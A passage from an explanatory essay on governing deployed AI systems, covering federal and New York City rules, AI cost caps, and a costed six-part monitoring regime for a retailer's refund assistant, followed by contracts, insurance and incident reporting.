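In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before use, a written impact assessment and continuing monitoring. An agency has to stop using a system that doesn't meet them, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

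New York's hiring law has a similar default. It bans the use of a tool that hasn't had a bias audit within the past year, but employers decide whether the law covers their tools. Federal agencies likewise decide which of their systems are high-impact, and they can't monitor a system that nobody has reported. In 2026 the state comptroller criticized New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that number includes only the tools agencies reported, so it can't show how many they left out.

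### What a spending limit measures

Companies are already scrutinizing their AI more closely because of its cost. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, one in five respondents, and one in four at technology companies, said that operating costs, including tokens, had limited their organization's use of AI. Rogelberg reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and in June capped token spending at $1,500 a month per employee.

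A cap like this requires a record of who spent what. It stops runaway bills, and it discourages padding by employees who need the tokens for real work. But it lets an employee waste $1,400 a month and blocks a colleague who could turn $3,000 of tokens into $10,000 worth of work. McKinsey's high performers reported cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as other respondents, so reaching a limit doesn't mean a tool is worthless.

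McKinsey lists managing AI costs and quantifying AI's impact as separate practices, and a company can do the first without the second. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the survey, writes with Tinkoff and colleagues that companies increasingly treat spending on chatbots as a necessary cost of doing business, like office software. Few companies measure their return on office software, so they may not try to measure it for chatbots either.

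Pressure to cut costs can also make quality worse without anyone noticing. Suppose the refund assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day at 40 cents each and gets 2 percent wrong, while a cheaper model costs 10 cents each and gets 5 percent wrong. Switching saves $600 a day but adds 60 errors, so it saves money overall only if each error costs less than $10. If each one takes $15 of staff time to fix, the retailer loses $300 a day by switching, even though its AI bill falls by three-quarters.

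Dividing the bill by the number of correct decisions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the cheaper model costs about 11 cents per correct decision and the better one about 41. To see it, the retailer has to know its error rate and put a price on an error, including errors that hurt only the customer.

### A workable minimum

A deployer can do much better than this without a research department. For the refund assistant, a reasonable minimum has six parts.

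The first is a baseline. Before the launch, an experienced returns clerk checks 400 randomly chosen recent decisions by the staff against the policy and the payment ledger. Suppose 12 are wrong, an error rate of 3 percent. The clerk records wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately, because the retailer has less incentive to notice the refusals.

The second is a staged release. For four weeks, the assistant handles a randomly chosen tenth of customers. Staff handle the rest, who serve as the holdout group.

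The third is a verified sample. The clerk checks 400 of the assistant's decisions in the first month and 100 each month after that, using the ledger and the log of opened files, not the assistant's summary.

The fourth is a stopping rule, which the retailer writes down before it sees any results. For example, it could pause the assistant if 20 or more of the first 400 decisions are wrong. How often this rule would stop the assistant depends on its true error rate:

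| True error rate | Chance that the rule stops the assistant |
|---|---|
| 3% (same as staff) | 2% |
| 4% | 18% |
| 6% | 83% |
| 8% | 99% |

The rule rarely stops an assistant that is as good as the staff and usually stops one that is twice as bad. It would probably miss a fault rate of 4 percent, which the retailer would need a larger sample to detect. One confirmed case of a serious fault, such as a payment to a stranger's account, should be enough to pause the assistant.

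The fifth is a named owner who can switch the assistant off without asking anyone, and a deputy for when she is away. The owner shouldn't be the manager who proposed the project. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organizational chart as proof of oversight, when real evidence includes the reviewer's name, what triggers an intervention, where a problem goes next, and a record of what happened.

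The sixth is an expiry date. Permission to run the assistant ends after six months, or earlier if the provider changes the model or the retailer gives the assistant a new tool. To renew it, the owner needs new results from a sample and a short holdout. New York's business chatbot stayed online for 22 months after journalists showed that it gave illegal advice, partly because keeping it online required no decision. With an expiry date, an official would have had to sign off on it again. The retailer could keep all of this in the kind of decision record the Microsoft researchers proposed.

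At five minutes per check, six minutes per conversation and $30 an hour, the first year would cost roughly this much:

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 400 staff decisions | 33 | $1,000 |
| First 400 decisions by the assistant | 33 | $1,000 |
| 100 decisions a month for 11 months | 92 | $2,750 |
| Staff for two four-week holdouts, at 40 conversations a day | 224 | $6,720 |
| Checking 400 staff decisions from each holdout | 67 | $2,000 |
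| Total | 449 | $13,470 |

With about 730,000 conversations a year, this cost is less than two cents per conversation. That figure excludes the savings that the retailer delays by releasing the assistant slowly. A shop with 20 refunds a week could skip the holdout and check every decision in under two hours a week.

Privacy is a harder objection. To check whether the assistant opened the wrong customer's file, the retailer has to keep a record of whose files it opened, and that record is personal data. The retailer could log file numbers without their contents, restrict access to the reviewer, and delete entries after a fixed period. But if it deletes them after a week, it can't investigate a complaint that arrives after a month.

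The procedure could also become a formality, with the owner renewing the permission every six months without reading anything. Planting known errors in the clerk's sample would show whether anyone is actually checking it. A stopping rule that had never stopped anything across dozens of projects would also be a bad sign, since some AI features are bound to fail.

### Contracts, insurers and providers

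Buyers can demand some of this in a contract. Before it signs, the retailer could ask for complete logs of the assistant's actions, notice of any change to the model, and a switch that keeps chosen customers with human staff. The Australian department that hired Deloitte could have required the firm to disclose its use of AI and check every reference before delivery. But a small shop has little bargaining power with a large provider and will mostly have to accept the standard terms. A buyer that does get what it asks for still has to use it, for example by reading the logs.

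Paying a supplier only for results may be a stronger incentive, but that depends heavily on how a result is defined. If a retailer pays for each "resolved" conversation, and a conversation counts as resolved when the customer stops replying, the supplier earns as much from customers who give up as from those who get their money back.

An insurer that covers the retailer's AI errors has an interest in how often they happen. It could refuse to cover companies that don't keep logs, or charge less to those with a tested stopping rule. But this interest extends only to errors that lead to claims, and a customer who wrongly loses a $30 refund will rarely make one. Insurance can also weaken the retailer's motive to check for errors, because the retailer no longer bears the whole loss.

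Providers can search for patterns across all the organizations they serve, sometimes without reading any conversations. A provider could count how many customer files the assistant opens per refund at each retailer and alert any retailer whose count suddenly rises. But the provider also sells the assistant, so it may be slow to tell retailers about a fault that none of them has noticed.

### Sharing incidents

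Deployers could also pool what they find, which would help with faults too rare for one company to recognize as a pattern. A useful report would give the system's version, permissions, and recorded actions, and explain how the deployer discovered the fault.

It should also say how many cases the deployer checked. In the earlier example, 1,000 retailers each reviewed 100 cases a month, and ten of them each found one in which the assistant had opened a stranger's file. If only those ten report, nobody can tell from the pool how common the fault is. If the other 990 also report their clean samples, the pool contains ten faults in 100,000 cases, or one in 10,000. Waymo's crash figures are similarly informative because the company also publishes the miles driven.

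Shared reports also make careful companies look bad if they omit the number of cases checked. A retailer that finds 48 of its 60 faults would report more than twice as many as one that finds 20 of its 200. If customers or regulators punish the first retailer for this, it will learn to look less carefully.

Aviation deals with this partly by keeping safety reporting separate from punishment. NASA, which has no power to fine pilots, has collected confidential safety reports from them since 1976. A similar body for AI could publish patterns without naming companies, while the most serious incidents still went to a regulator. But a customer choosing between two retailers couldn't find out which one had the faults. Under the EU's rules, reports go to authorities that can order recalls, and only serious incidents with high-risk systems must be reported, so nobody would have to report the ten odd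 refund cases or the 990 clean samples.
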